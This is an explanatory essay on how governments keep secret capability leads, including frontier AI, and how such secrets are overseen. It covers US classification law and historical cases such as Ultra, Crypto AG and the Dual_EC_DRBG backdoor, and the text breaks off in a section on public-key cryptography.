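# Secret capability leads and the oversight of frontier AI in national security settings

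## What a secret capability lead is, and whom the secret is kept from

A government has a secret capability lead when it can do something important that its rivals cannot yet do and conceals this from them. The best-documented case is from the Second World War, when Britain, building on Polish work, learned to read many of the radio messages that the German armed forces enciphered on a machine called Enigma. The public found out in 1974, when Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* (Ultra was the name for the intelligence that came from these messages). Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, wrote that no historical revelation had yet caused such a sensation. Historians had been explaining the war for almost thirty years without knowing that Britain had been reading German messages.

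A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, could give a government the same kind of lead, for instance in breaking into computer networks. Someone would then have to decide what to hide, and someone else would have to check how the government used the lead. Both jobs require distinguishing between the several different situations that the word "secret" covers.

### Leads and decisive leads

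A capability lead means being able to do something important that rivals cannot yet do, and to do it in time to be useful. Early in the war, codebreakers needed until 17 January 1940 to solve the Enigma setting for a message intercepted on 26 October 1939. They could break Enigma, but a message nearly twelve weeks old was of little use in naval operations. A lead can also come and go while the people and the basic technique stay the same. In May 1941 the Royal Navy captured a German weather ship and a submarine, with code books and the schedule of daily settings. From early June British codebreakers read all the German navy's radio traffic with its ships for about two months, and according to Deutsch the Germans attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys in that time. In August the captured schedule ran out, and the codebreakers had to go back to working out settings by machine.

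A decisive lead is a capability lead large enough to change the outcome of a war, a crisis or a political contest. It is much harder to establish than the lead itself, because it depends on what would have happened without the lead. People who knew the Enigma story well disagreed about whether it decided the war. Churchill told George VI that Britain owed its victory to the intelligence service that handled Ultra. David Kahn, a leading historian of codebreaking, called intelligence a secondary factor and thought the Allies would have won through manpower and industry even with the worst intelligence of the war. Deutsch thought Ultra may have been decisive in North Africa and the Atlantic between 1940 and 1943, and in the Normandy landing, but probably nowhere else. Anyone who calls a hidden AI programme "decisive" in advance is making a forecast, and should have to give reasons for it, given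 how much people disagree about a war that is over.

### What a government can hide, and from whom

The most complete secrecy covers even the fact that a capability exists. In the United States, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the records someone requests if their existence is itself classified, under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), as published by the Information Security Oversight Office. This is called a Glomar response. In 2026 the government's own appeals panel upheld two Glomar responses by the CIA, according to the office's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* listing.

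How a capability works can stay secret even after its existence is known. Winterbotham's book revealed that the Allies had read Enigma, but he wrote it mostly from memory. Deutsch thought Gustave Bertrand's book gave the better account of how they broke it. Bertrand's book had come out a year earlier, but hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed it because it was in French.

The secret can also be how the capability is used, meaning which operations or decisions it informed. British commanders had to act on decrypts without showing that they had them. With AI, use may be the secret that matters most from day to day, since it is already widely known that intelligence agencies use AI. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that legislators may not know whether officials used AI tools to produce a key intelligence report.

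A government can also acknowledge that it has a system but keep the test results secret. American officials may classify information about the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security. An AI model could be sold publicly and have a million users while its results on a network intrusion test stay secret.

Finally, the rules that govern a capability can be secret. For years, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some American spying, interpreted surveillance law in secret opinions. Congress later required the executive to review the important ones for release, and Patel says the released opinions, even redacted, let outsiders judge whether some of the programmes were legal. A rule can also be partly public. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI cybersecurity described in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier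 Models* (Edwards, 2026), relies on a classified threshold of cyber capability. Publishing a rule does not help much if it is vague. The Defense Department's public 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but Patel complains that it does not explain what "appropriate" means or who defines it.

A government could often publish the rules and the existence of a programme and keep the rest secret, and the court opinions are decent evidence that officials can release more than they first think. But the executive order lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. From a published rule about what a model may do in a foreign network, a careful reader can infer that the model can get into one.

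A government can keep a secret from rival states, allies, the public, and its own overseers. The main aim is usually to keep it from rivals. The public is often kept uninformed as a side effect, because anything the public is told also reaches rivals. Allies may get partial access. In 1939 and 1940 the French exchanged technical data and decrypts with the British, but flatly refused the Polish suggestion that all three should work in one place. Secrecy from overseers is the hardest to justify, since a legislator or inspector can be briefed behind closed doors. The argument for it is that each additional person who knows the secret increases the chance of a leak.

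| Secret | Held against | Did not hold against |
|---|---|---|
| That the Allies could read Enigma, during the war | Germany | Poland, France and the United States, whose specialists took part |
| The same fact, from 1945 to 1974 | Nearly all of the British and American public | Readers of Bertrand's 1973 book |
| The surveillance court's opinions, before their release | The public | The court's judges and the agencies that came before them |
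| A US programme under the tightest access limits | Staff of the office that polices classification | The director of that office |

### How classification works, and who can object

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American, so the American classification rules matter most here. Original classification is the decision of a single official, who can be the president, the vice president, an agency head or someone to whom one of them has delegated the power in writing. The official must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, be able to describe the damage, and choose one of three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. When in significant doubt, the official is supposed to choose the lower level or not classify at all. The executive order behind these rules forbids classifying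 information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research unless the research clearly relates to national security. The official must set an end date, ordinarily within ten years and at most twenty-five, with some exceptions. Harm to American codebreaking is one of the grounds for going past twenty-five years.

People who later use classified information copy the original decision to classify it. A person who summarises a Secret document marks the summary Secret, and agencies issue guides so that staff know how to mark new material on a familiar subject. One ruling that a certain kind of AI test result is Secret could therefore settle the status of thousands of later documents whose authors never considered whether such results should be secret. A leak does not declassify information, even if every newspaper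 reports it.

To see classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" the particular information. Because of the need-to-know requirement, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read all Top Secret information.

A compartment restricts access further, so that even people with a clearance see only the programmes to which they are admitted. The formal version in the executive order is the special access programme. Unless the president authorises someone else, only the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect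 it. They must also keep the number of people inside "reasonably small" and review each programme every year. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must report on special access programmes to the defense committees of Congress by 1 March each year. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small body in the National Archives that supervises the classification system, also has access to the programmes, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head can limit this to the office's director.

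People can object to a classification in two ways. Those who already hold the information may challenge its status inside their agency, and the order promises them protection from retribution. Members of the public may ask an agency to review a document for release. Both can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior representatives of the National Archives, the National Security Advisor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Justice, Defense and State. An agency head who is overruled by the panel can appeal only to the president, and the information stays classified during that appeal.

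The panel is badly backed up. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put its docket at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which exist because an agency missed a deadline. New procedures issued in August 2026 allow the panel to vote on sending such cases back to the late agency, and commit its staff to tracking them. The main weakness, however, is that a member of the public has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is impossible for someone who does not know that the programme exists. Insiders can describe it, but a tight compartment has few of them, and most work for the programme.

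Congress has the final say in certain declassification procedures (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Courts have much less power. The executive order creates no right to sue over a refusal to release information in the public interest, and judges have long been reluctant to review decisions about security clearances. The usual authority for this reluctance is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision in a narrow dispute about whether a civil service board could review the Navy's withdrawal of a clearance. The case has since become a standard citation for nearly unchecked presidential control over secrets. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress studied more than 180 later rulings and found that lawyers and judges had often misread it (reported by the Federation of American Scientists, 2009).

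The dispute over *Egan* is unresolved, and its outcome affects who can act as a check. Members of Congress and federal judges do not need clearances, but their staff do, and so do the private lawyers who represent whistleblowers. Mark Zaid, one of those lawyers, sued after President Trump revoked his clearance by memorandum, and in December 2025 a district judge blocked the revocation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge held that courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security but may ask whether the procedure was constitutional. The government appealed. In April 2026 a different federal appeals court held that *Egan* limits review of clearances but does not strip courts of jurisdiction (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). Three weeks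 later, a government lawyer told the judges in the Zaid appeal that no court could review a president's revocation, even if the reason for it was a refusal to pay a million-dollar bribe (Law360, *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*). If that view prevails, a president can remove most kinds of cleared overseer by revoking clearances one person at a time.

### What is different about AI

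An AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. For a frontier model, it means running a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are a file, so a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for and needs only enough chips to run the model. The risk of such theft is part of the background to a directive of June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, and to seek closer partnerships with AI companies.

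But capability depends on more than the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI system" to mean the weights and architecture together with things like the databases a model can search and the prompts that steer it, because these additions strongly affect what the model can do. A government could therefore hold a secret lead while using the same model as everyone else, if it had better data or tools to connect to the model.

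Private companies build most frontier models, and the main reason is money. A company can raise capital from investors, sell a model to millions of customers and spend the proceeds on the next one. It can also pay researchers far more than a civil service salary. An intelligence agency can do none of this on the same scale. Frontier AI therefore started out differently from wartime codebreaking, which governments ran themselves.

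A lead may first appear inside a company. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before, or instead of, releasing it to others. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems will exist inside companies first, and that some may never be released, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer as a private advantage than as a product.

The classification system is poorly suited to capability leads that companies keep secret. Under the executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A contractor who discovers something sensitive while working for an agency must protect it and report it to the agency, which then has thirty days to decide whether to classify it. But if a company makes the same discovery in its own work, the discovery is a trade secret.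 A security clearance gives no one a right to see it, and the government may not know about it.

### The double black box

*The Double Black Box*, an essay by the law professor Ashley Deeks for Just Security, gives the best-known account of what AI adds to the older problem. Deeks describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification hides them, Congress is short of staff and expertise, and courts mostly defer to the executive. AI is often a second, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell how a system reached its recommendation. When officials rely on AI for these decisions, outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials cannot fully explain it. Deeks worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink, which outside scrutiny would normally correct, but does not accuse the officials of bad faith. Deeks's proposals for restoring some of that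 scrutiny rely largely on Congress.

A cleared overseer who visited the British codebreakers working on Enigma could have asked where a piece of intelligence came from and learned which station intercepted the message, which machine found the setting, and which officer interpreted the German. The overseer could have checked each step. By contrast, an overseer with access to every compartment of an AI programme can inspect all the weights and still not learn why the system marked one truck in a drone video as a threat. Patel adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind such a system, particularly if a contractor trained it, and quotes Deeks's concession that companies might be "careless or untruthful" about that data.

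Human analysts, like AI systems, cannot always explain their hunches, and many of an AI system's outputs can be checked without knowing how it produced them. For example, one can see whether a deciphered message reads as sensible German, or whether a hacking tool gets into a network. Not knowing how the system works matters most when its output is a judgement with nothing to compare it to, such as a forecast of what an adversary will do next or a recommendation to strike. An overseer would then want to know how often the system had been right, but that record may itself be classified.

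## How governments have used a secret lead without revealing it

A secret lead is useful only if someone acts on it, and each action gives the other side a chance to work out what happened. A navy that can read enemy messages can sink every supply ship they mention, but after enough sinkings the enemy will wonder how the attackers find the ships and may change its ciphers. During the Second World War, the British had to decide almost daily whether to act on Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. After the war, the American and West German intelligence services avoided much of this problem by secretly weakening cipher machines before customers bought them, and the United States appears to have weakened a public cryptographic standard in a similar way.

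### When a secret is worth risking

The trade-off can be put as a simple rule. Act when

G > p × V

where G is the gain from acting, p is the chance that this particular action exposes the secret, and V is what the secret would still be worth if it survived.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret is worth 100 and each use carries a 2% risk of exposing it. The expected loss from each use is then 2, so the secret is worth using only when the gain is more than 2. Exposure comes on average at the fiftieth use, by which point gains of exactly 2 per use would total 100, the value of the secret. The timing varies widely, though. The secret is more likely than not to be exposed by the thirty-fifth use, but it has about a 36% chance of surviving all fifty.

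The rule is hard to apply. Nobody at Bletchley Park, the country house where the British codebreakers worked, could measure p, and p rises with use. One lost tanker looks like bad luck, but ten lost on ten different routes look like a pattern, so the tenth attack is riskier than the first. V changes too. If the war will end next month and make the secret useless, it is worth using the secret this month even if that exposes it. A government can, however, lower p. If a good cover story cuts the risk in the illustration from 2% to 0.2%, gains above 0.2 become worth taking. Most of the Ultra system consisted of ways to lower p.

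The Allies' written policy was stricter than the formula. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified review by USCIB, the American board for communications intelligence, reprints the joint regulations that took effect on 1 April 1944. They told commanders that a momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. Such a blunt rule made sense because a general in the field can see G clearly, but V is spread over every other front, and a leak in one theatre could cut off the source everywhere.

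### Ultra: controlling who knew

Early in the war, the British protected Ultra by telling their own side that Bletchley's best decrypts were reports from secret agents. Churchill privately called the material "Boniface", a name chosen, according to Deutsch, so that an enemy who came across it would think of a spy. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later told the Americans that officers who knew the truth used the reports properly. He said that some others guessed it and were dangerous because the codebreakers had no control over them, while the rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

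A cover source can therefore fail by being too convincing. Something similar may have happened in 1941, when Churchill warned Stalin of the coming German attack without revealing how the British knew. Stalin dismissed the warning, though he might have done so even if he had known the source.

By the end of 1943 the British had dropped the pretence about agents. Under the 1944 regulations a short list of people knew the real source, and strict rules governed what they could do with it. A message reached a field commander in these steps:

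1. Bletchley enciphered the decrypt again, using either a one-time pad (a key that sender and receiver use once and destroy) or special settings on a secure machine, and sent it by radio.
2. A Special Liaison Unit attached to the headquarters received and deciphered it. Only this unit held the ciphers, and it answered to the codebreaking organisation rather than to the local general.
3. The unit handed the message to people on a named list. At an army headquarters these were normally the commander, the chief of staff, the heads of intelligence and operations, and a few others whom the commander had specially authorised.
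4. The recipients used the message and then destroyed it or gave it back for destruction. They could not carry it outside the headquarters.

Ultra did not normally go below army level. Corps commanders could receive it if they were operating independently, but otherwise they got orders based on it, with no hint of where the information came from.

American headquarters added a specialist, the Ultra representative, who compared the decrypts with other intelligence and briefed the commander, usually each morning, in a guarded tent, van or trailer. A US Army report written after the victory in Europe, now in the National Security Agency's records, says that 28 officers did this job in total. Most had been lawyers, and only two were regular soldiers. Because colleagues were curious about the private office, the representatives worked under titles such as "Russian Liaison" and "GAF Specialist"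 (GAF meant the German Air Force).

The regulations also barred officers who had known Ultra well from moving to jobs where they might be captured, and required commanders to keep the liaison units away from any probable risk of capture. Armies had to use one-time pads instead of machines because German forces had threatened to overrun a headquarters in North Africa. The rule stayed in force in France, where a headquarters was much less likely to be overrun. A unit with machines could handle at least three times as much traffic as one with pads, so the forward headquarters, which needed speed most, had the slower system.

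The Americans hid Ultra from some of the allies fighting alongside them. The First French Army served under an American army group whose intelligence officers read Ultra but could not let the French suspect it. When urgent intelligence came in, the Americans concocted a roughly correct story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance and passed that on. The French protested for about six months that the Americans' estimates of German strength were far too low, and then began to trust them.

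### Ultra: hiding the source of an action

The regulations forbade attacking a specific land or sea target that Ultra had revealed until a reconnaissance aircraft or patrol had also gone to look. The search gave both the enemy and the Allied pilots and gunners an explanation for how the target had been found.

One morning a decrypt showed a large concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air commander's staff included the area in a visual reconnaissance, and the pilot reported the vehicles. Fighter-bombers attacked, and by evening their crews claimed more than 400 destroyed. In March 1945 a German message revealed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the Western Front. The Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby to make the choice of targets less conspicuous.

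Churchill worried about whether these precautions worked. In November 1941, after the British had used decrypts to sink two convoys carrying fuel and supplies to Rommel in North Africa, he asked Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, about a naval signal from Malta that gave convoy details. Menzies replied that the signal was based only on an aircraft's sighting of the ships (International Churchill Society, 2013).

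Written orders also had to hide their source, because the enemy might capture or intercept them. An order based on Ultra could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. The US Navy told its commanders in the Atlantic where German submarines were, but presented the positions as estimates from radio direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had invented a much better long-range detector. In the Pacific, the Navy added American slang to its messages to submarine captains to avoid suspicion about the source.

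The Germans lost a codebreaking success of their own by failing to conceal it. They had been reading British naval ciphers for years, and the Royal Navy had refused to believe the growing signs of it. Then the German submarine command sent its boats a message revealing that the information in it came from British dispatches. The British decrypted the message and replaced their ciphers.

Much of Ultra's value came from uses that left nothing for the enemy to see. According to the Army report, Ultra was worth more as a check on other intelligence than as a separate source of targets. Outside Brest, Ultra showed that estimates of the German garrison from other sources were 50% too low, and a count of prisoners confirmed this within a week. In Normandy, a captured pilot said that his unit was based near Essay. An intelligence officer who had never heard of Essay recommended bombing the airfield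 at Lessay instead. The Ultra representative knew from decrypts that Lessay was out of use and had the attack called off. Using decrypts to check other reports carries almost no risk of exposure, so under the formula it is worth doing even for small gains.

The rules still depended on people following them, since nobody could check every order and conversation. The representatives found the commanders' temptation to misuse Ultra "well-nigh irresistible at times", and daily reminders did not fully remove it. One representative hung up a poster that summarized the regulations in five precepts. At times the Allies were attacking so many villages behind the German lines that they could skip the cover. If a decrypt showed a German division assembling in a village, they added that village to the targets for the next formation to take off.

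German complacency also helped keep the secret. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a blog article that draws on published histories, reports that German investigators looked into Enigma's security several times and each time refused to believe that anyone could read it. They reasoned from the enormous number of possible settings and never tested the machine with real radio traffic, which would have included operators' habits and mistakes. It is therefore hard to say how much the Allied precautions helped protect the secret, since a more suspicious enemy might have seen through them.

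### Colossus

Germany's teleprinter ciphers were a more valuable source than Enigma. Hinsley (1992) explains in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that most Enigma traffic passed at army level and below, while the newer teleprinter ciphers linked armies and army groups with Berlin. The teleprinter messages therefore contained the high command's intentions and its assessments of the war. Bletchley began regularly reading the link between Berlin and Field Marshal Kesselring, the commander in Italy, at the end of May 1943. In March 1944 it broke the link to Field Marshal von Rundstedt, who would have to defend France.

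The cipher machine used on these links, made by the Lorenz company, added a stream of key characters from twelve wheels to the message. To read a message, the codebreakers had to find where each wheel had started, and there were far too many combinations to try by hand. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built an electronic machine called Colossus for the job. It started work at Bletchley in early 1944 and read the intercepted message from a loop of punched paper tape at 5,000 characters a second. For each trial setting, it stripped off part of the key and counted how often a certain statistical regularity appeared. The count for the right setting usually stood out, because wrong settings gave counts close to chance. The staff still had to find the remaining settings, partly by hand, and then decipher the message on another device, the Tunny machine, which Macfilos' *The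 Ultra Secret* (2021) lists alongside Colossus.

Decrypts from these links were distributed under the same Ultra rules. Together with other sources, they let the Allies draw up a list of 58 German divisions in the west before the Normandy landings. Hinsley says the list was wrong on only two points that mattered in the fighting. Planning an invasion around such a list is a very safe way to use a secret, because the enemy has no earlier version of the plan to compare it with.

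### Was Coventry sacrificed?

On the night of 14 November 1940, about three hundred German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to a popular story, Churchill knew from Enigma that the city was the target and let it burn to protect the source. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, traces the story to three books, beginning with Winterbotham's. If the story were true, it would be the most extreme known case of choosing V over G.

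The records do not support the claim that Churchill let Coventry be bombed in November 1940 to protect the secret of Britain's codebreaking. The historian Martin Gilbert (2008) found that on 12 November the decrypts revealed a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but not its destination. Air Intelligence suggested London, the Thames Valley, or the Kent or Essex coast. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was leaving for a weekend in the country when he read the latest intelligence. He turned back because he expected the attack to fall on London, and spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

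Gilbert was Churchill's official biographer and was writing in a magazine for Churchill's admirers, so evidence from the time is a useful check on his account. The Air Staff's own note, in the National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*, shows that the British did have a warning about Coventry. A German prisoner had told a room-mate that a colossal raid would hit Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November. Intelligence analysts at Bletchley doubted this and preferred the later information pointing to London. They were wrong, but this is a different failure from the one in the story. The prisoner's warning would have been an ideal cover source, so the British could have acted on it without putting Enigma at risk.

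The British also acted. At three in the morning on 14 November, the Air Staff ordered a counter-plan that included jamming the German radio beams and bombing the airfields. When the beams showed that Coventry was the target, the RAF kept fighters over the city and fire engines came in from the surrounding towns. These measures did not save Coventry. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley during the war and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, goes further and says that claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz have no substance.

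### Silence after the war

Recipients of Ultra signed a form acknowledging penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war. More than ten thousand people connected with Bletchley knew part of the secret, and for almost three decades very few of them talked.

Deutsch gives several reasons why the Allies kept Ultra secret after the enemy surrendered. They feared that Germans would use it as an excuse for their defeat. They also expected Moscow and some of their own citizens to accuse them of keeping it from an ally. Some of the techniques were still useful, and revealing Ultra would have prompted the Soviet Union to improve its ciphers.

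The British broke up most of the Colossus machines, and Flowers burned his drawings. Staff destroyed many other Ultra papers in 1945 or 1946. The armies' files contained no Ultra messages because the liaison units had taken back and destroyed each copy. Historians who used those files found the reconnaissance flights and the agents' reports, and often mistook the cover story for the real explanation. The first records came out in the 1970s, but Tony Comer, a former historian of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in an interview with Lomas (2022), *Profiles in intelligence*, that the release of wartime signals intelligence records began only in 1994.

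### Crypto AG

After the war many governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in Switzerland founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million and split the cost. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the agencies' names behind a foundation. Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported this in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), using internal CIA and BND histories that the newspaper obtained with German and Swiss broadcasters.

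The company had already been helping the Americans for years. Under an informal understanding with the American codebreaker William Friedman, Hagelin sold the best machines only to countries that Washington approved. Once the two agencies owned the firm, they could decide how its products worked. American and German specialists designed the enciphering methods, and Crypto built one version for trusted governments and a weaker one for everyone else. The output of both looked random, but the weaker version's had hidden regularities that made the key much easier to find for someone who knew the design. The designers wanted flaws that the usual statistical tests would miss and that the company could explain as mistakes if a customer found them.

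More than 120 countries bought Crypto equipment. In the 1980s it accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded, and the agency could read 80 to 90% of Iranian traffic. The Americans monitored the Egyptian president's messages home during the 1978 Camp David peace talks, and passed Argentine military secrets to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the equipment, so the CIA learned about them only indirectly, from what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

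Customers bought the machines because they were well made and came from a neutral country. Many governments had no cryptographers who could design an alternative or take the product apart. When customers became suspicious, Crypto reassured them. After Argentina complained following the Falklands War, the company sent its scientific adviser, a mathematician who knew about the CIA's role, to Buenos Aires. He said that the Americans had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that the main cipher machine was still secure, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

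The operation came closest to exposure when President Reagan used its intelligence too openly. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a Berlin discotheque in 1986, he announced in a speech that Libya had sent orders for the attack to its embassy in East Berlin, and described what the embassy reported back. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. Six years later, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the company's owners, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended their contracts when Bühler went public with his suspicions, but Iran soon resumed buying.

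The Bühler affair frightened the BND, which sold its share to the CIA in 1993. The CIA kept its stake until 2018. Both agencies applied the same rule to the same secret, but they disagreed about p and probably about V.

The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, a small committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated after the 2020 revelations and reported that November. It found that by the autumn of 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign intelligence agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. The service later used this knowledge to read foreign messages itself, in cooperation with the Americans. The delegation judged the cooperation lawful, but found that successive heads of the service had not told their defence ministers, and the current minister learned of it only in 2019. According to the CIA's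 history, an earlier minister, Kaspar Villiger, knew, but he denies this. Swiss police investigated the company in the 1990s and found no proof of tampering, while the intelligence service knew that it exported weak machines.

The delegation held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did. The ministers' own intelligence service had not told them about it, so they could hardly weigh the intelligence gained against the damage to Swiss neutrality.

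### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes American technical standards, approved four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Computers use random numbers to produce the secret keys for encryption, so anyone who can predict the numbers can predict the keys, however good the rest of the encryption is.

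Dual_EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions can be added together by a special rule to give another solution. If P is a point and s is a whole number, sP means P added to itself s times. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but working backwards from P and sP to s is infeasible with any publicly known method if the curve is large enough. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its state, and at each step it does two things:

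- output = the x-coordinate of sQ, with the top 16 bits removed
- next state = the x-coordinate of sP

An outsider who sees the output should learn nothing about the next state. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a secret number d such that P = dQ. This person sees an output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which gives a manageable list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives

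d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right. From then on the person can calculate everything the generator will produce. Internet protocols make this practical, since a computer often sends some random numbers openly at the start of a connection and then uses the same generator for its secret keys.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed this in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007, called *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They chose their own Q so that they would know d, and found that about 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. They were careful not to accuse anyone. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether it knew d for the official points, because elliptic curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of computing d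 from P and Q. The standard did not explain where Q had come from, but its appendix described how users could generate new points, which would have removed the danger.

Dual_EC was also much slower than its three alternatives, and other researchers had already found small biases in its output. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software library. In December 2013, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator into its products.

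Three months earlier, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica had published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. They described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. No one has published d, but the structure of the generator, the unexplained point, the payment and the memos together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

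Within days of the Snowden story, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. It removed the algorithm from the draft standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015. A panel of outside experts said the agency should hire more cryptographers of its own and be free to reject the NSA's advice. The distrust extended to Simon and Speck, two new NSA ciphers that delegates to the International Organization for Standardization turned down in 2018, although nobody had shown a trapdoor in either.

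A trapdoor of this kind is supposed to be safe for its owner's side because only the holder of d can use it. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Outside researchers found that in 2012 someone had replaced the Q in Juniper's software with a different one. Whoever knew the number matching the new Q could then read traffic that Juniper's customers, including some in the American government, thought was private.

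### What the targets could have noticed

With Ultra, Crypto AG and Dual_EC, the targets kept trusting their own encryption, and anything odd could always be put down to a lucky patrol plane, an engineer's mistake or a clumsy design approved by a standards committee. The risk of exposure came from different sources. Ultra was most at risk when commanders acted on it, so the use-or-protect rule fits it best. Crypto's owners also had to worry about every capable engineer they hired. Dual_EC's design was public from the start, and using it to read messages would have left no trace, so its risk hardly depended on how often anyone used it.

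The sign that the Allies were reading Enigma, through Ultra, was a run of successes that patrol flights and direction finding could not plausibly explain. The Germans could have tested whether Enigma was broken by announcing a false meeting point at sea only in Enigma and watching whether anyone came. At Crypto, the sign was that the company, whose owners were hidden, kept overruling its engineers in favour of weaker designs. In 1977 it fired an engineer after he fixed the machines in Syria and the NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. The sign in Dual_EC was an unexplained constant in a method that had no obvious advantage over the alternatives.

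Some people noticed warning signs at the time. German naval officers asked for investigations, Crypto's engineers complained to their managers, and Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk six years before the Snowden documents. None of them could prove what they suspected. To act on the suspicion, a navy would have had to replace its cipher machines in the middle of a war, and a foreign ministry would have had to admit that it had been buying insecure ones for years.

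## How long secret leads have lasted, and what ended them

Suspicion alone seldom ends a secret lead, as in the cases of Enigma and Crypto AG. Measuring three periods separately helps show what does. The lead lasts until a rival can do the same thing or has found a defence against it. The secret lasts until outsiders learn of the capability. The useful period lasts as long as the holder gains something from the capability. With Ultra, the lead and the useful period ended with the war in 1945, but the secret lasted until 1974.

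| Case | The lead | The secret | Profitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | The concept: January 1970 to June 1976. Cocks's method: November 1973 to April 1977 | 1970 to December 1997 | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | 1974 at the latest, to 1990 | The technique: to 1990. IBM's early knowledge of it: to 1993 | In defence, from the mid-1970s. In codebreaking, not public |
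| Atomic bomb (United States) | July 1945 to August 1949 | From the public: to August 1945. From Moscow: to about 1942, before there was a bomb | August 1945, and debatable after that |
| Stealth aircraft (United States) | December 1977 to about 2010 | The technology: to August 1980. The F-117 aircraft: to November 1988 | Mostly from 1991, after the secret was out |

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept its secret for twenty years after losing its lead. The US Air Force's lead in stealth lasted about twenty years after it gave up the secret.

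### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Giving every pair in a group of n people its own key takes n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 people. By the 1960s, distributing keys was a serious expense for the British armed forces.

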